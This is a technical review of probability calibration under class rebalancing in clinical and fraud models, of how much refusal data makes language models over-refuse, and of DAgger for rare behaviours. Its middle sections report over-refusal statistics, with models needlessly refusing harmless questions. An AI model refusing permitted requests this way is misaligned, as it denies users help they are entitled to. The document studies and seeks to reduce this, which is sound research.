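Stating the threshold in the prompt has worked poorly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, telling them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given level. With the level at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the level from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even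 when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. A cautious model may therefore be following the wording of the prompt without weighing the costs.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering almost every question even when the stated penalty for errors made abstaining the better choice in most cases.

The developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes" and corrected it using questions with known answers. With this method, raising the threshold can never make the system answer more questions. The method scored better than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%, but when Moon made the correction on one set of questions and used it on another, the method scored worse at 75%. An agent in an unfamiliar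 emergency would also be relying on a correction made on different cases.

Rewards can put the costs back into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an error. Answering then pays if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

so a penalty of 50 calls for about 98% certainty. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to different ones, so a developer who changes the costs may have to train again.

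## What have medicine and fraud detection learned about rebalanced data?

Training on rebalanced data makes a model overestimate the risk of the rare event, usually without making it better at distinguishing risky cases from safe ones. Clinical researchers have found this repeatedly since 2022, and fraud researchers derived a formula that corrects the most predictable part of the error. Most models in both fields output one probability for one decision, so these findings apply only partly to a policy that drives a car or a model that writes text.

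### Ranking cases and estimating their risk

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases where the event happens above cases where it doesn't. Researchers usually measure it by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random case with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, the event happens in about 10% of the cases where it predicts a 10% risk.

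Two numbers summarise calibration in a study by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted risk, and let $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of a probability. The calibration intercept $a$ and the calibration slope $b$ come from two regressions on test data:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{event}) = a + \operatorname{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \operatorname{logit} P(\text{event}) = a' + b\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat p).$$

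An ideal model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It combines calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better.

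In the earlier example of 100,000 frames, the best possible policy predicts 10% in the 1,000 lookalike frames and 0% elsewhere. Its AUC is 0.995 and its Brier score is 0.0009. A policy that predicts the base rate of 0.1% in every frame is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks no frame above another. Its Brier score is 0.0010, barely worse. When an event is this rare, neither good calibration nor a low Brier score shows that a policy has learned when to stop.

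### How a 10% risk becomes 99%

A developer could balance the example by keeping all 100 stop frames and a random 100 of the other 99,900. Of the 1,000 lookalike frames, this keeps all 100 with a stop but only about one of the 900 without. A stop is now right in about 99% of the remaining lookalike frames, so a policy that fits this dataset perfectly predicts a 99% risk where the true risk is 10%, just as it would with a weight of 999 on stops.

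Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analysed this distortion. Let $p$ be the true probability that a stop is right, given what the model sees, and let $\beta$ be the chance that undersampling keeps a frame without a stop. A frame is a stop with probability $p$, and undersampling always keeps it. It is not a stop with probability $1-p$, and undersampling then keeps it with probability $\beta$. Among the frames that remain, the probability of a stop is therefore

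$$p_s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s - p_s + 1}.$$

Here $\beta = 100/99{,}900$, or about 0.001. A true risk of $p = 0.1$ gives $p_s = 0.991$, which the correction converts back to 0.1.

The same relation is simpler in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \operatorname{logit}(p_s) + \ln\beta$. Balancing shifts every prediction by the same amount, so it changes the intercept but not the ranking or the slope. In the example, the intercept becomes $\ln 0.001$, or about −6.9. The Brier score rises from 0.0009 to 0.0088, while the AUC stays at 0.995.

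A developer can also keep the predictions and change the threshold. To stop whenever the true risk exceeds 2%, the balanced policy has to stop when its prediction exceeds 95%. With the usual threshold of 50%, it stops whenever the true risk exceeds 0.1%. This treats a missed stop as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, only because the data contained 999 ordinary frames for every stop.

The correction is exact in theory, but at this level of imbalance an error of one or two percentage points in the balanced prediction can change the decision. If the balanced policy predicts 98% instead of 99.1%, the corrected risk is 4.7%. If it predicts 99.9%, the corrected risk is 50%.

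Undersampling can still improve a ranking in some cases. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, point out that it pushes low risks further apart, which makes them easier to rank, but also leaves the model less data and so makes its estimates noisier. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the estimates with the full data and $\nu_s$ the variance after undersampling. By their approximation, undersampling ranks two cases with similar risks near $p$ more reliably if

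$$\frac{\beta}{(p + \beta(1-p))^2} > \sqrt{\frac{\nu_s}{\nu}}.$$

With the $\beta$ from the driving example, the left side is 999 for risks near zero, 1 at a risk of 3% and 0.1 at 10%. The right side is normally above 1. Balancing might therefore help the policy rank frames with tiny risks, but it would make frames with risks around 10% harder to rank.

### What the clinical studies found

The case against rebalancing in medicine began with logistic regression, which predicts log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated datasets that varied in the number of patients (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the event (30%, 10% or 1%). They trained models on the original data and on data rebalanced by undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples. They repeated each of the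 24 scenarios 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 simulated patients.

Rebalancing never raised the median AUC. At an event rate of 1%, every rebalancing method had a median intercept of −4.5 or lower, close to the formula's −4.6, whereas models trained on the original data stayed within 0.05 of zero.

The team then predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, of whom 20% had cancer. With a 50% threshold, ordinary logistic regression found 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours. After rebalancing, it found around 70% of the cancers but cleared around 76% of the benign tumours. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 19% had much the same effect.

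The difference matters once doctors choose their own threshold. If they decide to refer women whose risk of cancer is above 30% to a cancer surgeon, a rebalanced model will lead them to refer far more women than they intended, because by the formula its prediction of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9% in these data. When the team weighted needless referrals at the rate implied by the threshold, using the rebalanced models at thresholds of 30% and above did more harm than referring nobody.

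In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024), Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the test to more flexible models. They used six algorithms, each with four rebalancing methods and without rebalancing, and trained the resulting 30 models on 2,000 simulated datasets in each of 18 scenarios, with event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%. On average, no model trained on rebalanced data was better calibrated than the same type of model trained on the original data.

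The effect of rebalancing on ranking depended on the algorithm. At an event rate of 2%, undersampling raised the median AUC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82. It lowered the AUC of XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, from 0.82 to 0.79. Rebalancing can therefore help an algorithm that handles imbalance badly. But ordinary logistic regression scored 0.84 on the original data, so switching to it would have worked just as well.

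Simulated patient data may be unrealistically clean. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients to predict outcomes such as diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care. Event rates ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. The team invited the developers of several published models to retrain their models, changing only the class distribution, and then tested every model on data with the original distribution.

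The median change in AUC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Undersampling did improve one ranking, raising the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar, but the model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The team tested only full balancing, so milder ratios might do less damage.

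Many of the calibration errors are close to what the formula predicts. The table compares the predicted and measured intercepts for four of the models.

| Task and model | Event rate | Formula | Original data | Oversampled | Undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
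| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

The formula works well for undersampling in all four cases but fails for the oversampled model in the last row. A model as flexible as gradient boosting can fit repeated examples individually without raising its predictions much elsewhere. Something similar may explain Byrd and Lipton's finding that example weights can lose their effect in large networks. The formula also fits some of the study's other models less closely.

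Rebalancing can easily go unnoticed. In one of the ten datasets, the "original" model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30, although only about 3% of patients died of that cause. Full balancing would produce an intercept of about that size, so the original training code may already have weighted the classes.

Other published models have the same problem. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model whose developers gave each death 124 times the weight of each survivor. If the model responded fully to those weights, it would predict an 87% risk for someone whose true risk was 5%. A clinician who took that number literally could badly misjudge the patient's risk.

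Rebalancing remains common despite this evidence. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 34,000 works that cite the original SMOTE paper. In papers that propose a new variant, the variant beats plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that have a winner. Independent studies find that the gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tune the threshold. The paper also estimates that 37% of applications use SMOTE before splitting off the test data, based on a random sample of 300. Artificial training examples can then be blends of test examples, which inflates the results.

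### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predictions to match outcomes in data with the natural event rate. The simplest method estimates only a new intercept. Platt scaling estimates an intercept and a slope, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never decreases. None of these methods can move a lower-ranked case above a higher-ranked one, so recalibration can't repair a poor ranking.

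Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, concludes that one recalibration step removes the damage from resampling, but Carriero and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested.

Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets with class imbalances from 1.9:1 to 70:1. The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between the average prediction and the actual event rate, averaged over ten equal ranges of predictions and weighted by the number of cases in each. SMOTE raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061, but undersampling raised it to 0.186. Platt scaling lowered the SMOTE models' ECE to 0.021, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.025.

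Carriero and colleagues recalibrated their models by re-estimating only the intercept, which cannot change the calibration slope. At an event rate of 2%, XGBoost had a median slope of 0.84 when trained on the original data and 0.22 after SMOTE, and it was still 0.22 after recalibration. At that slope, if the model gives one patient 99 times the odds of another, the real odds differ by a factor of less than three. Platt scaling might have corrected this, but the team didn't try it.

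Which method looks worse depends on the measure. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with 2% events, XGBoost had a Brier score of 0.21 after undersampling and 0.03 after SMOTE, which agrees with Liu that undersampling does more damage. But the slope was 0.52 after undersampling, so the undersampled model was less distorted than the SMOTE model once the intercept was corrected. Undersampling seems to cause a large error that is mostly a simple shift. SMOTE's error is smaller on average but harder to correct, because the artificial examples also change what the rare class looks like. Liu also found that applying the formula to SMOTE models did not improve calibration (ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096).

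ECE can also be small when the error on a rare event is large. In the driving example, a policy that predicts 99% instead of 10% in every lookalike frame has an ECE of 0.009, because those frames are 1% of the data. Liu reports the same average increase in ECE for SMOTE and calls it small. Most of Liu's datasets had far more positive cases, so an increase of that size mattered less there.

The most alarming result in Liu's study came from a dataset with a 70-to-1 imbalance, where undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The dataset had only 34 positive cases, so undersampling left about 50 training examples. Liu blames the tiny sample, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing. A model that learned nothing from a balanced dataset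 and predicted 50% for everyone would have an ECE of 0.486. Correcting for the shift in class proportions might therefore have removed much of the error, but Liu tested recalibration only after SMOTE.

Liu also didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the experiment doesn't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. SMOTE had raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it was 0.848 after Platt scaling. Part of the drop came from holding back 30% of the training data to fit the scaling.

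Results from individual clinical models vary as much as the larger studies:

- In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, about a rare heart complication of Kawasaki disease, an oversampled model predicted about 19 times as many cases as occurred. A new intercept cut its Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The slope was already 0.94, so a shift was nearly all it needed.
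- *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reports a much larger cost of SMOTE than Liu does. ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.179 for logistic regression and from 0.030 to 0.129 for XGBoost, so the type of model can't be the whole explanation.
- In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, about stroke patients who reach hospital late, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.123 after recalibration. Without SMOTE, it scored 0.122 with no recalibration at all.

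The stroke result is probably the best guide for a developer. Recalibration often works, but it mostly restores what training on the original data would have given. Rebalancing first is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, and a developer has to test that for each model. Recalibration also uses up held-out examples of the rare event. In Liu's most imbalanced dataset, only about eight positive cases were available for recalibration in each round.

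The formula needs no held-out data, but it assumes that the model responds fully to the change in the training set. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that the formula can produce poor probabilities for random forests. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes limits to Platt scaling after undersampling.

### Fraud: varying stakes, late labels and few investigators

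Card fraud is rarer than most of the events in the clinical studies. It makes up about 0.17% of transactions in the best-known public dataset, which the payments company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles collected. Plain accuracy is misleading here, according to the dataset's description on OpenML, just as it was for the policy that never stops.

Calibration matters in fraud detection when a bank ranks payments by expected loss, because balancing the training data preserves the order of the risks but can change the order of risk times amount. Suppose a bank can check only one of two payments. One is for €1,000 with a 1% risk of fraud, so the expected loss is €10. The other is for €300 with a 10% risk, so the expected loss is €30. The bank should check the second. A perfect model trained on a balanced version of the public dataset would put the risks at 86% and 98%. The expected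 losses would then appear to be about €860 and €300, and the bank would check the first payment instead.

*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* (2014) reports that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss saves more money than traditional methods, but requires probabilities that reflect the real risk. In its tests, models trained on the full dataset served this purpose significantly better than models trained on undersampled data.

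If a bank checks the riskiest payments regardless of amount, only the ranking matters. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system in which investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may ignore further alerts if too many are false. The researchers therefore measure the share of frauds among the $k$ alerts that investigators can handle, and count several alerts on one card as one. An AUC calculated over all transactions does not account for this limit.

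Some of the same system's labels are wrong, and many arrive late. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the alerts and record whether each payment was fraudulent, but they don't check most other payments. The system labels an unchecked payment as genuine if the customer doesn't report fraud within a waiting period, typically around a month, so a fraud that nobody notices enters the training data as a genuine payment. Fraudsters may also have changed their methods by the time the labels arrive.

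The investigated payments are recent, but they are a biased sample because the model picked them for looking suspicious. The undersampling formula doesn't apply to them, since it assumes selection depends only on whether a payment is fraudulent, not on what it looks like. The team therefore trained one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then combined their predictions. They found this effective in tests on more than 75 million transactions from three years.

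### What carries over to policies and language models

The clinical findings carry over best to parts of a system that make one judgement at a time, such as a detector for a school bus's signals or a classifier that flags harmful requests. A developer can train such a component on the original mix of examples, measure its calibration on that mix and set the threshold according to how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If rebalancing improves how the component ranks examples, the developer can keep the rebalanced data and recalibrate afterwards.

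To extend the undersampling correction to a policy that chooses among several actions, the developer divides each action's predicted probability by the factor by which training over-represented that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is risky for large networks, whose predictions may no longer reflect the extra weight. If a network still predicts the correct 10% chance of a stop after training with a weight of 999 on stops, the correction would reduce it to 0.01%. The developer should therefore check the predictions on held-out data before correcting them.

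The lesson that rebalancing seldom improves ranking is less certain to carry over. Clinical models usually use at most a few dozen measurements, such as age or blood pressure, which experts chose because they matter. A driving policy has to learn from raw images what a stop arm looks like, and extra weight on the right frames can change what it learns. For example, a policy completed more drives when Wen and colleagues gave changepoints more weight.

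Neither recalibration nor a new threshold can help a policy that has not learned the signal at all. For example, the policy that predicts 0.1% in every frame is already perfectly calibrated.

An error rate also means something different when a system acts repeatedly. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% affects one healthy patient in a thousand, but a car that makes ten decisions a second would have 36 false alarms an hour if each decision were counted separately. Because successive frames are closely related, good calibration on individual frames isn't enough to tell how often the policy misses a whole stop.

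A policy's actions also affect its later inputs. Changing the threshold of a cancer model barely changes which patients come to the clinic, but a car that brakes more often will spend more time at low speed with other traffic close behind. Its predictions may be badly calibrated there if the demonstrations contain few such scenes. A developer should therefore measure calibration on the policy's own drives as well as on recorded ones, and repeat both measurements after changing the threshold.

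Language models that escalate to humans have a labelling problem much like the one in fraud detection. If people review only the escalated cases, they find the false alarms but not the misses, just as fraud investigators rarely see the frauds that raised no alert. Reviewing a random sample of the cases the model handled alone would reveal some of the misses, but the sample has to be large if misses are rare.

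To check the calibration of a language model's refusals, a developer would first have to estimate how likely the model is to refuse a given request, however it words the refusal, for instance by sampling many responses and counting the refusals. Even a well-calibrated estimate would only predict whether the model will refuse, whereas a clinical model predicts whether the patient has the disease. To decide whether the model should refuse, the developer needs labels showing which requests are harmful.

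## How many refusal examples does a language model need before it refuses too much?

No single number or percentage works for every model. A few hundred refusals among 20,000 ordinary examples can make a small language model much safer, but larger numbers also cause over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The choice of examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. The most promising results come from training on harmful requests together with harmless ones that closely resemble them.

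### From a few hundred refusals to too many

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, mostly paired with refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions with responses. Without these additions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The average harmfulness of its responses fell with as few as 100 additions, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the data) reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But with 2,000 additions (9% of the data), the model was needlessly cautious in more than half of its responses to 50 harmless prompts. The team kept the ordinary examples fixed, so the number and share of refusals rose together, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

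Those 50 prompts came from an early version of XSTest, now a common test of over-refusal. The full version (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions, 25 for each of ten ways a question can sound dangerous. Some use a word with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), a figure of speech such as killing time, or a harmless target such as weeds. Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, a historical event, or personal details of public or fictional figures. Two types combine discrimination with nonsense, such as asking why white grapes shouldn't have children. The test also has 200 harmful questions that differ from the harmless ones by only a few words, to detect models that answer everything.

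An early Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Removing Meta's standing instructions to the model lowered full refusals to 14%, so training was only part of the cause.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the training experiment on three newer models, adding 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often each model responded safely to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. OR-Bench and CoCoNot are other collections of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

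| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 27% | 28% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 34% | 66% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 21% | 41% | 6% |

The same amount of refusal data had different effects on different models. The measured rate of over-refusal also depended heavily on the test, so a developer who used only CoCoNot would have found little over-refusal.

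### Training on nothing but refusals

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda, with no ordinary examples. Its refusals of such requests rose from 9% to 85%. Unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%.

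Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a service receives ten harmless but alarming requests for every harmful one, and the test results carry over to real use. For every 100 harmful requests, the training prevents about 26 unsafe responses and causes 720 needless refusals. It is then worthwhile only if an unsafe response is at least 28 times as bad as a needless refusal.

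A modest number of harmless examples made a large difference to over-refusal. In another run, the team combined 32,000 refusals with 5,000 harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15% when the responses to the harmless requests came from an outside dataset, and 5% when Qwen3-8B wrote them. Training on the model's own responses also modestly increased unsafe responses.

Refusals made up about 87% of the data López-Ávila's team used to train Qwen3-8B. They made up only 5% in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, whose models refused 21% to 34% of XSTest questions. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-8B could already follow instructions, whereas Lu's team started with base models. López-Ávila's team also trained Qwen3-8B to keep its predictions on harmless requests close to its original ones. Even so, the share of refusals in the training data is a poor guide to how much a model will over-refuse.

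### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Training on one prompt also changes how a model responds to others. Suppose the model takes a training step of size $\eta$ on a harmful prompt $x$ with the refusal $y$. For another prompt $x'$, the log-probability of the same refusal changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x').$$

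The refusal becomes more likely for $x'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions. Lu and colleagues measured a closely related similarity among harmful prompts, alarming but harmless prompts, and ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones was high and barely changed during training, so refusals learned on one group spread to the other. Partway through training, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for an ordinary request about hurricanes.

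The wording of refusals seems to add to the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons for refusing. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two tests of harmful requests.

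| Form of the response | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
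| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered, but made it do slightly worse on one of the two safety tests. The polite opening caused almost as much unnecessary refusal as the apology, although it has nothing to do with refusing. When a fixed opening appears only in responses to harmful requests, the model can apparently learn to produce it in response to a few alarming words, without using the rest of the request.

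Kim and Kim also trained models with the stock sentence added only to responses whose requests contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons only. The other four words also lowered the answer rate, by 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop, for "money", is less convincing because models trained with the other words became nearly as reluctant to answer questions about money.

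Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what is left of harmful requests when the harm is removed. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse such a request also teaches it to associate these phrases, which the team calls refusal triggers, with refusing. After safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused 71% of the requests with the harm removed, up from 4%. It refused only 45% of versions the team had reworded to be much less like the originals.

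The team then trained the model on 248 of these harmless requests alongside the refusals, and compared the result with training on about 22,000 generic instructions. The table shows how often the same Llama 3 model refused requests in harmless tests, and how often it failed to refuse the harmful requests in SorryBench.

| Test | Before safety training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
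|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The model trained on matched examples refused far fewer harmless requests but was somewhat less safe. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of matching, since refusing 96% of maths problems is an extreme result, and the models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on a similar mixture still answered ordinary instructions. However, a second test also suggests that similarity matters. Replacing the matched requests with reworded versions less like the harmful ones raised refusals of everyday requests from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

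### When more safety data doesn't help

Adding randomly chosen safety examples can even make a model less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks. Such fine-tuning can erode refusals, as training web agents does, so they mixed in random examples from three public safety datasets to try to prevent this. For some combinations of model, task and dataset, the added examples made the model much safer, but for others they made it more willing to answer harmful requests than if it had received no safety data.

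This is partly because many examples teach a model nothing new. The team sorted harmful prompts by whether the model already refused them, then paired every prompt with the same refusal sentence. Training on the prompts the model had not refused gave better protection in all three models. This explains why some safety data has little effect, but not why it would do harm. Poor responses might be one reason. Bianchi and colleagues built their dataset from an existing collection of harmful prompts, but the original responses often weren't refusals and some were unsafe. They had GPT-3.5 generate new responses and reviewed these by hand.

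Zhang and colleagues developed a finer measure of what a model lacks. They averaged the model's internal activity over refusals and, separately, over harmful answers, then scored any response by how much closer its activity was to the first average than to the second. The most useful examples are those whose reference response scores much higher than the model's own response to the same prompt. With safety data equal to 1% of the task data, the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B was 59% when the safety examples were chosen at random and 14% when they were chosen this way.

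The variety of the examples also matters. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to topics such as biological weapons or fraud. They kept the features that were active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, and built a training set by repeatedly choosing the prompt that added the most new features per word. A Llama 3.1 model trained on 1,200 prompts chosen this way gave unsafe responses to an average of 8.9% of harmful requests, compared with 13.1% when trained on 1,200 random prompts from the same source.

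Refusal examples should also cover different ways of phrasing a request. Bianchi and colleagues found that training a model to refuse questions, such as how to break into a house, protected it less well against instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. A thousand refusals of questions may therefore protect a model less than a smaller set that includes both questions and instructions.

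A very large dataset can also bring little benefit. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak and another on a random 2,400 of them. The average rate of unsafe responses was 10.1% with the full set and 10.2% with the small one, and the model trained on the full set did worse on four of the six measures. On the Llama model, however, the full set lowered the rate from 17.7% to 10.8%.

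### Contrasting examples near the boundary

The same team also varied the proportions of two kinds of example while keeping the total at 2,400. Some examples were harmful requests with safe responses. The others were harmless requests that a language model had rewritten until they sounded dangerous enough to trigger a safety filter. The same model checked that the rewritten requests were still harmless. The table shows average results for the Llama model.

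| Training examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Alarming but harmless requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The balanced mixture halved over-refusal but raised the rate of unsafe responses by about two percentage points. The experiment tested only three mixtures, which is too few to identify the best ratio.

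Li and colleagues report that their 2,400 examples gave a better overall balance than datasets of 19,000 to 262,000, but their combined score weights unsafe responses and needless refusals roughly equally. On Qwen3.5-9B, their balanced set led to 9.7% unsafe responses and 15.9% needless refusals. One of the larger sets, which contained only harmful requests, led to 2.8% unsafe responses and 40.4% needless refusals. If alarming but harmless requests were again ten times as common as harmful ones, the larger set would be the better choice only if an unsafe response were at least 35 times as bad as a needless refusal. An unsafe response to one of the most dangerous requests might well be that bad.

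López-Ávila and colleagues placed their contrasting examples even closer to the boundary by pairing harmless and harmful requests on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is for a text condemning the force as malicious. After the team added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data, needless refusals on new pairs fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%.

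The improvement was limited to prompts like the added examples. In a later comparison, adding the harmless halves cut needless refusals on political pairs from 53% to 5%, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13%. A developer therefore needs contrasting examples for each boundary that matters. The team also tried about 12,000 harmless prompts of 18 kinds that sound alarming, and these reduced over-refusal on XSTest. But the 18 kinds include all ten in the test, so the result is weak evidence of a general improvement.

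Lu and colleagues first trained the model to make its representations of 250 harmless XSTest questions less similar to those of 500 harmful prompts, then trained it on the same 1,000 refusals as before. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of needless refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95% to 94%. When they instead added the XSTest questions to the ordinary training data, needless refusals fell to 47% in Qwen2.5-7B and did not change in Llama 3.

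The evidence favours contrasting examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests over any fixed percentage of refusals. However, the main training experiments used models with only 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, many of them released in 2023 or 2024. Qwen3.5-9B is newer but also small. Today's leading models are far larger and probably better at telling requests that merely sound alarming from harmful ones, so they may need a different number of refusal examples. Bianchi and colleagues left open whether the number required changes with model size. A developer would have to train the model in question on several mixtures and measure both unsafe responses and needless refusals for each.

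## What can teach a behaviour that demonstrators almost never show?

Developers can ask experts what to do in situations the learner gets into, reward the learner for good outcomes instead of having it copy actions, or train it on written rules and the reasons behind them. The first two methods work only if the rare situation comes up somewhere, whether on a road, in a simulator or in a set of questions. Training on rules and reasons can work without examples of the situation, but the developer then has to check that the learner behaves as intended when the situation does come up.

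### Labelling the learner's own situations

An expert who brakes early never shows what to do at full speed with a pedestrian close ahead. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that collects labels where the learner goes instead:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
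2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action was right in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

Suppose a drive has $T$ steps and the best available policy has error rate $\epsilon$ on the collected situations. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds and data, DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant. For behaviour cloning, the corresponding limit is $T^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on situations the expert encounters.

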